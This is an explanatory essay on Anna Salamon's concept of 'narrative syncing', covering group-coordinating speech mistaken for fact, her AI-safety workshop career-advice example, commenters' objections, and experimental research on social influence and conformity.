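# Narrative syncing and information sharing: Anna Salamon on group-coordinating speech mistaken for fact

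## What narrative syncing is and how it differs from information

Narrative syncing is speech whose main purpose is to align how a group thinks or talks about something, rather than to describe outside reality. For example, a child might start a game by announcing that the sand is lava. Anna Salamon proposed the term in *Narrative Syncing* (2022), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. She contrasted it with information sharing, which is speech meant to report or predict something whose truth does not depend on anyone's saying or believing it. She thought groups need both, but she worried that people often mistake narrative syncing for information and that a group's reasoning suffers when they do.

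Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. Her main example comes from workshops on AI risk that CFAR ran with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in that field. The post is dated 1 May 2022 and has 48 comments, according to her author page on the forum. She offered the idea tentatively. It seemed clear and useful to her based on her own model of the matter, but few other people had checked it, and she asked readers for a better name. Neither she nor her commenters measured anything, so the case for the distinction rests on examples and argument.

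### The puzzle behind the post

Salamon called the post a partial attempt to make sense of "On Doing the Improbable", which MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky posted on 28 October 2018 (riceissa, *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*). Yudkowsky had noticed that most people seem to need enormous faith in a project to stick with it. He was thinking of his own long projects: a series of essays on rationality, a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction, and research on making advanced AI safe. He thought other people would have quit any of these after the first few months of real difficulty unless they had given it about ten times the odds of success that he gave it at the start.

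Yudkowsky guessed that people need to see roughly a 70% chance of success before they will carry on through bad times. His two figures imply that he started at about 7%, though he gave no such number and both figures are impressions. He thought a person could honestly rate a project's chances a hundred times higher than cautious outsiders would, but he denied that good reasoning could reach 70% on projects like these. Someone who needs 70% to keep going but honestly estimates far less can quit or come to believe something untrue. He did not want to be everyone's cheerleader, and he asked whether any organisation had solved the problem without bad reasoning or extraordinary charisma. A reader reminded him that paying people well for interesting work also helps.

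Not all of his commenters thought there was a puzzle. One asked why someone who is unpaid, not driven to do the work, and doubtful that it will succeed should keep at it. The reply was that a 30% chance can be enough when the stakes are high. If someone would happily work at a 70% chance of success, and agrees on reflection that 30% justifies the same effort, then something has gone wrong if they stop working at 30%. Another commenter pointed to startup founders, who work very hard on ventures with less than a 30% chance of success. This is evidence against a universal threshold, but the same commenter acknowledged that founders are an unusual group.

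Two other comments come closer to what Salamon later described. One reader had interviewed a couple of people with product management experience at San Francisco Bay Area technology companies, and both said that nobody can run a project there without appearing almost certain that it will succeed. (They got round this by aiming for a smaller goal that was almost certainly achievable, useful in itself, and a step towards the risky one.) Another reader suspected that many unmotivated people had never been convinced. In this reader's imagined conversation, Alice urges Bob to join an important project. Bob doubts her reasons but cannot say why, so he says he is convinced. When he does no work, he blames his motivation, and Alice tries to fix that, though the real problem is his doubt.

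Bob's "I am convinced" sounds like a report of his beliefs, but he says it to avoid an awkward refusal. Similarly, a manager who says "we will ship this" seems to be making a forecast, but she may be trying to hold a team together. Salamon made this connection in a comment on her post. She thought most startups have a plan that the chief executive "believes" mainly to anchor the group, and that the staff feel pressure to endorse, though they might not accept bets on it. Some chief executives had told her that they felt this pressure and found it hard to live with. If she is right, this explains part of Yudkowsky's puzzle, because some of the inflated odds were not estimates.

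### The definition and its examples

Salamon introduced the distinction with six example sentences. Three are narrative syncing: someone explaining a game says "The sand is lava; if you touch it you die"; someone starting a colloquium, or reinforcing an agreement about it, says "Colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays"; and someone setting a norm says "We don't shout around here". The other three are information sharing: it will probably rain tomorrow, 3 + 5 = 8, and people in another organisation seem to avoid shouting and to shun those who shout. In the last example, the speaker takes no stance on whether the norm is good.

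Salamon defines narrative syncing as speech whose primary purpose is to coordinate the speaker and some other people on how "we" think or talk about something around here. In information sharing, the speaker does not intend the sentence to become accurate because people think, say or believe it. For example, whether it rains doesn't depend on what anybody says this evening, but whether the sand counts as lava in a game depends entirely on the players.

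The two sentences about shouting show the difference most clearly because their subject is nearly the same. A newcomer could learn from either that shouting will lose them friends. But the member who says "we don't shout around here" is helping to uphold the norm, while the outside observer who says that people in another organisation don't shout is only describing it. If people there shout all day, the observer is mistaken. If people shout all day in the member's own office, she may already know that and be trying to stop it.

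All six sentences have the form of ordinary statements, so grammar doesn't show which are narrative syncing. In her follow-up comment, Salamon suggested a practical test: look for pressure not to disagree, and ask whether it comes from a wish not to spoil a shared game or upset the group's coordination. A child who objects that the sand doesn't look like lava spoils the game, and the other children will tell him so. Someone who admits to liking pineapple on pizza may also hear groans, but Salamon did not count those, since nobody's plans depend on agreement about pizza.

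One commenter did count them, taking narrative syncing to be any passing on of information about social rather than physical reality, whatever the motive. The commenter also thought that most people who enforce a norm are only copying a familiar pattern. This objection has some force, because Salamon defines the term by purpose, and norms often persist after people no longer have a purpose in keeping them.

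### One sentence, two jobs

Suppose a university department has no colloquium, and its new organiser says at a staff meeting, "Colloquium is at 3pm on Wednesdays." The sentence is not true yet. If her colleagues turn up, it becomes true because she said it and they went along. A colleague who dislikes the hour will ask for 4pm rather than tell her she has the facts wrong. If everyone ignores her, she has failed to start a colloquium, but she has not misinformed anyone.

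A year later a visiting student asks the department secretary when the colloquium meets, and hears the same words. This time the department has already set the day, and it doesn't depend on what the secretary says. If the staff moved the meeting to Thursdays last week, the secretary is wrong and the student will come on the wrong day. The student could sensibly ask "Are you sure?", which would have been a strange question at the founding meeting.

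Many real cases fall between narrative syncing and information sharing. Salamon's explanation of the example includes a speaker who reinforces something that is already common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the third week of term, the organiser repeats her sentence to colleagues who half remember it. The sentence is already true, but repeating it helps keep it true, since people come at 3pm on Wednesdays largely because they expect the others to.

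### Performatives and the rules of make-believe

Several commenters thought that philosophers had already described this idea. In his 1955 Harvard lectures, published as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin described a class of sentences he called performative utterances. To utter a performative is to perform an action, or part of one. It does not describe or report anything, and it is neither true nor false. People use performatives to name a ship, leave a watch to a brother in a will, or bet sixpence that it will rain tomorrow. The person who bets on rain makes a wager by speaking, which the forecaster in Salamon's rain example does not.

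Austin also noticed that performatives commonly look like statements of fact. He traced many old philosophical puzzles to people mistaking utterances for plain statements when the speakers intended something different. Salamon's complaint is similar, but it concerns confusion in groups rather than in philosophy.

Since a performative cannot be false, Austin worked out how else it can fail. It misfires if no accepted procedure exists for the act, if the wrong person attempts it, or if the participants carry it out incorrectly or incompletely. A speaker who promises with no intention of keeping the promise has still promised, but has abused the procedure. Some of Austin's examples would fit in Salamon's post. At a party, someone choosing sides says "I pick George", and George replies that he isn't playing. On a desert island, one castaway orders another to fetch wood and learns that he has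 no right to give orders. In *Performative and assertive updates*, the linguist Krifka describes an impostor who tells a man that he is under arrest. The fitting reply is that the impostor isn't even a police officer, rather than that he is lying. The same check works on the colloquium, where "Who put you in charge?" is a fair answer to the organiser at the founding meeting but would baffle the secretary.

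Narrative syncing differs from performative speech, though, because it also covers later repetitions of a sentence. One commenter pointed out that on the usual definition the colloquium sentence is a performative only until somebody schedules the event, and found this odd. The commenter likened narrative syncing to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of choice, in which an agent decides as though settling the output of every instance of the same reasoning at once. On that picture, many people on many occasions share the decision to hold the colloquium on Wednesdays, and no single utterance makes it happen.

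According to the encyclopedia article *How to Do Things with Words*, which shares its title with Austin's book, Austin concluded that his distinction could not stand in its original form and turned to the different acts a speaker performs in making any utterance. This suits Salamon fairly well, because she asks only about a sentence's primary purpose, so a sentence can inform and coordinate at once. It also means that sentences probably cannot be sorted cleanly into two groups. In *Austin in the Lab*, Kornmesser and Bauer (2023) caution that arguments over Austin's distinction have generally relied on the individual scholar's own linguistic intuitions. The same caution applies to Salamon's six examples, which rely on her intuitions.

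One reader remarked that narrative syncing is much the same as the performative utterance. Another replied that a performative is something one person says, while syncing is an act that needs at least two people. Austin's text does not really support this distinction. A bet generally needs a taker, and he held that a promise must normally reach a hearer who understands it as a promise, so the person who says the words often cannot complete the act alone.

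A better contrast is in what other people have to do. The department has to keep turning up on Wednesdays, and the children have to keep treating the sand as lava, or the arrangement ends. The taker of a bet only has to say "Done" once, and a will can pass on a watch without the family agreeing to talk about the watch in any particular way.

A commenter connected the lava example with Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe*, which uses the phrase "principles of generation" for the rules that make things true within a game or story. Once the players accept that sand is lava, a child who points at a patch of beach and shouts "There is lava there!" has said something fictionally true, but she would be wrong if she pointed at a rock. A single syncing sentence can therefore make many later statements right or wrong. This makes the distinction between syncing and information hard to notice from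 inside a group, because most of what people say within the game is accurate reporting, given a rule that somebody laid down earlier. The commenter thought "narrative syncing" was broader than "principles of generation", since it includes the practices that maintain such truths as well as those that establish them, and wanted to extend the analysis from games to etiquette.

### Disputes over the name

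Salamon had asked for a better term, and readers suggested several, including "cheerleading", "coordination through presupposition" and "coordination". One reader objected to coining any jargon, saying it would move the forum's language further from ordinary English. Two of the complaints are about more than taste in wording.

One commenter called the term a horrible misnomer because "narrative" and "information" are not opposites. The commenter argued that a coordinating statement can contain only facts, and that people share information in order to coordinate in the first place. Another reader gave the example of a host who announces, "My birthday party is this Saturday!" The host has made a decision and states it as a fact so that her friends will plan their weekend around it, but she is also telling the truth. This reader argued that decisions are also predictions, and that the speaker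 is not being dishonest as long as she really expects what she announces and is not merely insisting on what people ought to do.

This objection works against the label, since anyone who hears "narrative" as "made-up story" will misjudge both the host and the colloquium organiser. It is weaker against the definition, which depends on what a sentence is for and what its truth depends on, and doesn't require a syncing sentence to be untrue or empty. But the birthday party shows that disguised narrative syncing, Salamon's name for the harmful variety, can't just mean coordination phrased as a factual statement, or every party invitation would qualify. The listener must also be wrong about what is going on. The host's friends aren't wrong, because they know that it is her party and that she chose Saturday.

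The other complaint is that "syncing" suggests a neutral update between computers and hides that somebody is exerting influence. A commenter who posts as AllAmericanBreakfast preferred "leadership language" for this reason. The reader with the birthday party agreed that the word implies a false symmetry. Two friends who ask where the other is and look for a spot halfway between are syncing. The speech Salamon describes is more often like one person with the authority to decide announcing where everyone will meet, on the understanding that anyone who goes elsewhere is not part of the group.

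Austin's castaway example supports them, since an order fails when the speaker has no authority. But "leadership" fits some cases badly. The child who proposes the lava game may have no rank, and ordinary members of a group enforce "we don't shout around here" on one another every day. The word also has a positive ring, which AllAmericanBreakfast thought appropriate, while allowing that such language gets in the way when a group would do better with many independent judgements than with one uniform action.

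One commenter proposed that each person assigns a rough level of power to everyone else, and that the more power a listener assigns to a speaker, the more readily he hears her statements as coordinating the group rather than as expressing her opinions. Nobody has tested this in the discussion, but it implies that a speaker can sync a group without meaning to if her listeners credit her with an authority she does not think she is using. Salamon came to believe that something like this had happened to her when workshop participants asked what careers they should go into.

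## The career question at an AI-safety workshop

The participants who asked Salamon about careers were attending AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of four-day workshops that CFAR and MIRI ran in a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, California. According to MIRI's web page for the series, the organisers looked for people from communities whose style of thinking seemed suited to the problem, such as functional programmers. They charged nothing and paid for travel from anywhere in the world. Participants took some of CFAR's reasoning lessons and attended sessions on forecasting, where the technical problems in AI safety might lie, and possible lines of research.

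### Teachers who were also recruiting

The workshops also helped MIRI find staff. CFAR (2019) reported that it had begun running AIRCS with MIRI in 2018 and had since given the project about a third of its staff time. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) wrote that its hires and job trials typically came from AIRCS, and that it expected to run ten workshops in 2020, up from eight in 2019. According to CFAR's *August Newsletter*, eight alumni had taken new full-time jobs in AI safety by August 2019, and roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role.

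The series stopped in early 2020 with the pandemic. Salamon explained in October 2021 that MIRI had sponsored AIRCS to hire for particular research programmes, and had since ended those programmes. Another forum user had guessed that CFAR was about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI. She agreed that this had been true for the past few years but said it no longer was.

So a participant who asked a staff member for career advice was often talking to someone who could help him get a job. Salamon's influence went beyond jobs. In *Narrative Syncing* she acknowledged that she consciously helped decide who belonged to the community and which ideas counted as legitimate, and that she let this show at AIRCS. She had expressed a similar worry in October 2021, when she wrote that CFAR was now taking more care not to organise its people around a shared story they would have to pretend to believe.

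### Three answers to Alec

"Alec" is a composite of the participants with whom the career question went badly. He asks what careers he should go into if he wants to help with AI risk. When real participants asked this, Salamon sometimes felt frustrated before she replied, partly because of how they asked, and she didn't understand why.

In her first version, Salamon tries to tell Alec the truth. She says that she isn't sure, that her own picture of how the world might get through safely is confused, and that she would mostly recommend developing an inside view, meaning his own worked-out model of the problem. She mentions that MIRI is hiring engineers and scientists, that another researcher she thinks well of wants machine-learning engineers, and that more and more groups that describe themselves as working on safety want people with that skill. But she knows of no ready-made career that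 is reasonably sure to help. Alec looks frustrated or angry and asks why he even signed up for the programme. Salamon wonders whether people just want her to simplify so they can believe the world is easier than it is, but she notices that she is still confused.

In the second version, Salamon goes along with what Alec seems to want. She says it is probably best for most people to study machine learning, or computer engineering broadly, and then apply to AI-safety organisations, and that mathematics or physics is another decent bet. She adds that he could work on an inside view by imagining how he would program a safe AI if he had an unlimited computer. Alec says "Okay." This time it is Salamon who is unhappy, and she comes away feeling vaguely contaminated.

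Salamon later came to think that Alec had been asking for narrative syncing. On this reading, he wanted to know which careers would make her, MIRI and the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) regard him as committed and as a real member who deserved support. In her candid answer, she declined to tell him without saying so, though the rest of her behaviour at the workshop suggested that she did help decide such things. In her simple answer, she gave him what he had asked for. He could take it as a promise that if he studied machine learning, she and the people she could influence would count him as part of the effort, and that she would share responsibility for his choice. She thinks she felt uneasy because she wasn't willing to promise that.

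The third version is the answer she wished she had given. She tells Alec that "we" try to have a culture in which the group has no approved answer to his question and people form their own inside views. She adds that money is abundant, so a smart PhD student who develops a promising research direction is almost certain to find funding for it, and she offers to help him look. She will also share her own views, but warns that she may change them and that others in the field may disagree. Salamon pointed out that this is still narrative syncing, because she is asking Alec to accept a norm, but she does it openly and doesn't present it as a fact about AI. She also admitted that she might be misleading him about how "we" really do things.

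All three answers advise Alec to develop an inside view, and the candid one, which annoys him, has the most specific information about jobs. This fits Salamon's diagnosis that something other than information was at stake. But the third answer differs from the first in several ways at once, since it is warmer, states a norm, and offers practical help with money. Salamon also doesn't give Alec a reply to it, because this conversation never took place.

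### How the promise of funding held up

The remark about money was ordinary information sharing, and it described the spring of 2022, two years after the last AIRCS workshop. That February, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had launched a charity called the Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other fields. The fund planned to grant between $100 million and $1 billion that year, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*.

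FTX collapsed in November. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, quoted the resignation letter, in which the staff warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to. Other funders also tightened. The Long-Term Future Fund gave small grants of the kind Alec might have needed. In 2023 it was unsure how much money it would have, so it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that met its standard, according to a comment under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*. One applicant there had waited about four months without an answer.

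Money has since become plentiful again. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, at $409 million for 2025 and an expected $1 billion for 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, but *Closing the LTFF* directs individuals with early-stage projects to a successor fund and mentions that other funders are interested in distributing billions of dollars from AI company employees. Salamon's statement would therefore be roughly right today, but someone who gave up a salary because of it in May 2022 could have been in serious trouble by the end of that year.

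### What else Alec might have wanted

Several readers thought Salamon had misread Alec. The commenter Taran imagined an Alec who was looking for resources rather than superiors. This Alec learns from the first answer that the field has no agreed research directions and that he must come up with his own, which he could have read in a blog post without travelling to a workshop. His question about why he signed up is rude, but Taran thought he had a point. Like Salamon, Taran preferred the third answer, but for a different reason. Alec learns from it what the community can do for him, since he will be among other people working out their own ideas and can get paid if he has a good one.

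Taran and Salamon would disagree about how Alec would react to the third answer without the offer of funding. He should still be fairly content if Salamon is right, because she has told him plainly how membership works, but annoyed again if Taran is right. Nobody has tried this, and the three scenarios as written fit both accounts.

Another commenter defended Alec from a newcomer's perspective. A computer scientist who has just learned about AI risk and wants to contribute would naturally ask someone with experience. The commenter thought it uncharitable to conclude that such a person only wants to belong, and would feel rather insulted by the third answer, which seems to criticise Alec for asking. While learning to cook, the commenter had asked how much salt to add, and the teacher said "I don't know", which sounded like a refusal to help. A useful teacher would have explained that the amount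 varies, and that cooks add a little, taste and adjust.

Someone replied that in AI safety no one knows how to cook, so the equivalent advice is to try to figure the whole thing out yourself, which the first answer had included. The newcomer still saw a big difference between "I don't know" and "after years of research, we still don't know". Even a beginner could say the first, but the second tells Alec about the state of the field, which he can use to make decisions. This is a good criticism of the candid answer because it explains Alec's frustration without assuming he wanted anything but information. The newcomer acknowledged that they might be missing context, such as the social norms of the San Francisco Bay Area.

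Another commenter's experience gives Salamon's reading some support. The commenter once thought they needed information when they needed encouragement, and had a confusing hour-long conversation in which they kept looking for signs of acceptance while the other person kept offering information. This is only one recollection, but it comes from someone who was in Alec's position rather than Salamon's.

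In a follow-up comment, Salamon conceded that the example isn't persuasive on its own and that she could imagine different people in Alec's position wanting different things. Her account is good evidence of her own unease and of her part in deciding who belonged, but weaker evidence of what Alec wanted, because she inferred that from people's expressions and manner, sometimes years later, and doesn't report asking any of them. The example shows how a request for membership could be mistaken for a request for advice, but not how often this happened at AIRCS. Salamon noted that not all participants were like Alec.

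### Should anyone tell Alec what to do?

One commenter accepted much of the diagnosis but thought the third answer doesn't solve the problem. If Alec tends to treat whatever Salamon says as an order, he will treat "form your own inside view" as an order too. The commenter suggested that Salamon point out the habit as it happens, explain why she doesn't want to give Alec orders, or refuse to answer until he acts like his own boss. Another reader disliked the last idea because it makes help depend on a secret rule, and wanted staff to work out what newcomers need to know and tell them. The first commenter replied that the rule shouldn't be secret, and that if Alec isn't hearing statements as information, that is the most useful thing to tell him.

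A different reader questioned whether Alec would do better without orders. Planning a career to reduce AI risk is a poor first exercise in independent thinking, because the stakes are high and it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was right. Without guidance he may give up, be unable to decide, or listen to somebody who has no qualms about giving advice. This reader thought the third answer would nudge him towards independence, and that a nudge might be all he could use at first.

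The critic of orders granted that some people need instructions, and would advise them to leave AI risk alone for now and practise on things that interest them and give clearer feedback. The other reader pointed to comparatively routine jobs in the field, and saw no harm in a parallel structure for people who want direction. The critic objected that Alec might come to believe the world's survival depends on his task, which is probably false and would put him under great pressure. He might also end up working for whoever had gained control of the group's story by fraud. The two never settled this, and the answer depends partly on how much useful work the field has for people who need instructions, which neither tried to estimate.

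### Two rewritten answers

Two readers drafted replacements for the third answer. One was bothered that Salamon generalised about the whole group, and rewrote her opening so that she speaks only for herself. In this version she says she has no specific best answer and suggests that Alec form his own model of the problem. The reader thought this was more personal, equally helpful, and free of narrative syncing. Another commenter liked the revision but noted that Salamon's version, unlike her first answer, addresses the possibility that Alec is asking what people do around here. If he is, the personal version doesn't tell him, and neither did the candid answer. A further comment adds that the group's view might matter to Alec even if he rejects it, because he will have to work with these people and knowing their norms will help.

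The other draft came from a reader who had met Salamon years earlier and remembered her as so unusually respectful of other people's opinions that it could be intimidating. The reader thought that when Alec asks for direction and she answers him as an equal, she gives him a responsibility he may not feel ready for. She also doesn't acknowledge that it is frightening to offer half-formed ideas to very intelligent people who have thought about the subject for longer. The reader also thought she was neglecting the possibility that "go and study machine learning" is the right answer. In the redrafted reply, the reader writes that most people in the field currently guess that machine learning, computer science and safety organisations are best for most newcomers, but that some disagree and no one really knows. The reader advises Alec to start with computer science if he has no better idea, develop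 his own view as he goes, and drop the advice as soon as he stops believing it is right for him.

This second draft suits more of the competing readings of Alec's question than any of Salamon's three answers. It gives Taran's Alec something he can use, tells the newcomer about the state of the field, and tells an Alec who wants to belong what most members think. It does less to address the worry about Alec taking orders, since an obedient Alec could remember "computer science" and forget the rest.

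### Arthur Milchior's account

Unlike Alec, the logician Arthur Milchior was a real participant, and he described his experience at length in a review of AIRCS. MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* directed readers to the review and to the discussion with staff that followed. Milchior had applied to work at MIRI, which invited him to the workshop before deciding whether to offer him an internship.

Milchior found the mix of reasoning lessons and recruiting very awkward. The lessons asked participants to practise on a problem from their own lives, and one of his biggest problems was that he needed a salary. The person teaching him to solve it might also have a say in whether he was hired. Someone from MIRI told him to think of the workshop as a place to meet people and not as a job interview. Half a week after it ended, the MIRI recruiter told him his application wouldn't go further. The recruiter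 later confirmed in the comments that the workshop had made the difference, and thought this was reasonable because Milchior had little background in AI safety. Salamon replied that AIRCS was only partly for recruiting, that his comments made sense to her, and that the staff were still looking for a better format.

Milchior also asked something close to Alec's question. The lectures had left him unsure what a person could concretely do about AI risk, so he asked the staff, and one of them told him to read the forums where researchers discussed the problem and to write down any ideas he had. He also wanted to ask why MIRI wanted developers and what he would be doing there, but bringing up the job felt in bad taste, and he expected a rejection anyway. This gives some support to the newcomer's reading, because Milchior did want to know what the work was. It also supports Salamon's point about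 her position, since the staff's power over his application helped keep him quiet.

Milchior and Salamon disagreed about one thing she had said. He wrote that she "gave us a rule" not to talk about AI safety to people who hadn't said they wanted to hear about it, because some people panic when they take the danger seriously. When he asked for details, she told him that he could mention the subject but should hold back the specifics until the other person was sure. The recruiter called this a substantial misunderstanding. Salamon said that neither she nor AIRCS had such an official rule. She usually followed one herself, and she often told people about her own caution when they asked whether they should spread the word. Milchior answered that he had understood it as a general rule rather than a workshop rule, like not showing pictures of slaughterhouses to people who haven't chosen to look.

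Neither of them used the term "narrative syncing", which Salamon proposed two years later, so applying it here is an interpretation. On that interpretation, Salamon described her own habit and Milchior heard a norm for the group, perhaps because she was teaching the session and he hoped to join MIRI. She thinks the reverse happened with Alec, who wanted a group norm when she thought he was asking for facts. The interpretation also lends some weight to the worry that newcomers will take even a careful answer as an instruction. But nobody has produced a recording of the session. Salamon may have put her habit more firmly than she remembered, or Milchior may have misremembered what she said. When another participant corrected a different part of his review, Milchior wrote that he was becoming alarmed at how much he had got wrong.

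## How disguised syncing damages a group's reasoning

Alec's confusion led to an awkward conversation, but Salamon thought the same kind of confusion could make a whole group reason worse. *Narrative Syncing* describes two harms. In direct misunderstanding, people mistake a social move for information or a prediction, and change their beliefs in ways they wouldn't if they understood the move. In inquiry-dampening, people feel pressure not to voice their own views on a question that sounds factual.

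### Direct misunderstanding

Here is an example of the first harm, with invented numbers. Suppose a newcomer to a research group gives a project even odds of success, or 1 to 1. Five members then tell her that it will succeed. If all five have studied the project independently, and each judgment is good enough to double the odds, she should raise them to 32 to 1, or about 97%.

But suppose only one member has studied the project, and the other four repeat his conclusion to show their support. Their four statements add no evidence, so she should double the odds only once, to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If she can't tell the two situations apart, she will be 97% sure when she should be 67% sure. She may then repeat the conclusion herself, and the next newcomer will hear it from six people.

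The four echoes would do no harm if she recognised them as echoes. She would count only one judgment, and would also learn that four people were committed to the project, which is useful to know before joining. Nobody in the example has to lie. Salamon compared knowing about disguised narrative syncing to knowing that people sometimes lie, but stressed that most people who sync this way don't think of it as harmful.

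### Inquiry-dampening

Salamon gave two examples of questions on which this can happen: whether it is harmful to advance machine-learning research, and whether a particular person chose good groceries for a workshop. Both sound like questions that people could answer by investigating. But if someone praises the groceries mainly to establish that "we" appreciate the volunteer who bought them, a participant who found little he could eat has to choose between keeping quiet and seeming ungrateful. If he keeps quiet, the organisers will probably buy the same food next time.

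The same is true of the machine-learning question, where much more is at stake. If a group has settled on an answer so that its members can work together, a member with evidence against that answer may keep that evidence to herself. Salamon thought the damage could also spread, because people who learn to watch what they say on one subject may start doing so on others.

The two harms can add up. Suppose all five members have now studied the project. Three found evidence that doubles the odds, and two found evidence that halves them. A newcomer who hears everyone should end up at 2 to 1. If the two doubters say nothing, she hears three favourable judgments and reaches 8 to 1, or 89%. If they repeat the agreed line to avoid trouble, she is back at 32 to 1.

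### What experiments have found

Psychologists have studied parts of both harms, though Salamon doesn't rely on any experiments. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students, in 12 groups of 12, sat in separate cubicles and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw their group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the rest. They earned money for estimates close to the truth, but not for agreeing with each other.

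When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate. The researchers used the geometric mean, which a few enormous guesses distort less than they distort an ordinary average. For the murders, the students' first guesses had an ordinary average of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, and the true figure was 198. As the estimates converged, the true value ended up closer to the edge of their range, and the students became more confident. Someone who asked such a group for advice would find twelve people who nearly agreed, and could easily trust them too much.

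The students themselves did not do worse, though. Lorenz and colleagues used an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

Each error is a squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the estimates from the group's average. If diversity falls and the error of the group's average stays the same, the average individual error must also fall. So the typical student gained by looking at the other answers. The loser is anyone who treats the twelve final estimates as twelve separate pieces of evidence, as the newcomer does in the invented example.

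This helps explain a study that seems to contradict the first. In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) had American undergraduates answer 16 questions, discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answer again. The second answers were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while students who worked alone did not improve on any. The researchers also found a benefit when they reanalysed the Zurich data with their own measure and tests. But they mainly compared individual errors, where the identity would lead us to expect a gain. Their students could also give each other reasons, unlike the Zurich students.

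Exchanging reasons seems to matter. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) put 240 people into groups of four. They told half the groups to share and combine their first guesses, and the other half to break each problem into parts and work out a new estimate together. The groups that worked through the problem made smaller errors, though the difference was modest and barely statistically significant. This fits Salamon's worry about inquiry, since a group that only shares conclusions loses some of the benefit of talking.

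Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that influence concentrated in a few people tended to improve a group's estimate when the first guesses included some wildly high ones, and to worsen it when the guesses were spread more evenly. So experiments on estimation don't support a general rule that influence makes groups less accurate.

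None of these studies put people under much pressure to conform, and Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out group pressure and authority. Solomon Asch's experiments, which began in the 1950s, provide closer evidence for inquiry-dampening. In them, people judged the length of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people in Bern. Each participant sat with five people who secretly worked for the experimenters and gave wrong answers aloud in six of the ten rounds. Participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time under this pressure, and 25% of the time when they could earn money for being right. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed to the group's.

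These results show that people often go along with a group in public, even when it costs them money. But we can't tell from a wrong answer given aloud whether the participant doubted his own eyes or just didn't want to stand out, and only the second dampens inquiry. The participants were also strangers with no shared project to protect, whereas Salamon was concerned with people who need each other's cooperation. The pressure might be stronger in the groups she describes, but these experiments can't show whether it is.

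### Four kinds of narrative syncing

After readers questioned whether disguised syncing was common enough to worry about, Salamon divided narrative syncing into four kinds. In the simplest kind, such as "The sand is lava", everyone knows they are playing a game.

Listeners can easily mistake the second kind of syncing for information. Salamon's example was many of the statements about covid by Anthony Fauci, a leading US public health official during the pandemic, if an article she linked to was correct. That condition still matters because people dispute whether he misled the public. Harvard Kennedy School's *A "Noble Lie?"* (2025) is a teaching case about the controversy over his statements on masks. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, attributed claims that he had lied to a widespread misunderstanding about science.

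The evidence is clearer for Fauci's statements about herd immunity, the point at which enough people are immune to stop a disease spreading. Econlib, an economics website, quoted him saying he put the threshold at 70 to 75% when polls showed that only about half of Americans would take a vaccine. When newer polls showed 60% or more, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit" and went to 80 or 85%. The New Republic also reported that he had acknowledged shading the figure. This is still an awkward example of narrative syncing, because Fauci seems to have adjusted a number to influence how many people got vaccinated, which is closer to an ordinary misleading forecast than to settling how a group will talk.

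The third kind pressures people not to disagree. After a long and painful argument about where to eat, someone says irritably that Gambi's is a great restaurant and that everyone has agreed to go there. This probably won't give anyone false beliefs about Gambi's, but anyone who would still rather go elsewhere will keep quiet.

The fourth kind both misleads and silences listeners. Salamon's example is "The 9/11 terrorists were cowards", said to set a norm for how people will talk rather than to share an honest impression. Some listeners will take it as a judgment of the hijackers' characters. A listener who thinks people can be brave in an evil cause will realise that this is a bad time to say so.

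Salamon called this combination her "real nemesis". She thought it was fairly common and made groups reason noticeably worse than they would if they could coordinate without the pressure. It is worse than either problem alone because each normally leaves a way out. If a statement is misleading but nobody minds questions, a listener can ask how the speaker knows. If people feel pressure but understand that someone has simply made a decision, they can go along with it and keep their own opinions. When the two problems occur together, some listeners form a false belief and the people who could correct them say nothing.

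Salamon predicted that most syncing that could be mistaken for information would also discourage disagreement, which is partly why she thought the cluster deserved a name. Nobody in the discussion tried to check her prediction by collecting cases.

### Looking for the pressure

Salamon's test for narrative syncing is whether a wish to protect the group's coordination creates pressure not to disagree. A start-up's plan for success usually meets this test, because an employee who says "I don't think this will work" puts that coordination at risk. An employee who calls the company's logo ugly may also get frowns, but Salamon expected the pressure to be weaker and its sources to be mixed. Some colleagues will be thinking of the designer's feelings, others will like the logo, and only a little of the pressure will come from a shared story that everything at the company is awesome.

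Salamon's most useful example is a newcomer who joins a long discussion and questions something everyone else has been assuming. The others don't want to argue about it again, so one of them "explains" why it is true in a tone that invites the newcomer to give in. The newcomer feels a little rude for not being convinced. The explanation may contain good arguments, but its purpose is to keep the discussion from being interrupted. She classed it as narrative syncing disguised as information exchange.

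The test is hard to apply because it depends on people's motives. One commenter imagined a group that bans peanuts because some members have allergies, and wasn't sure whether the resulting pressure protects a shared game or just shows that those members cared more about the rule. The commenter also suspected that people enforce conformity on trivial matters as practice for important ones. If so, the groans about pineapple on pizza might count after all. Salamon suggested that people who take offence at a remark are usually, perhaps always, trying to enforce narrative syncing. Her logo example seems to be an exception, since some of the people frowning do so on the designer's behalf.

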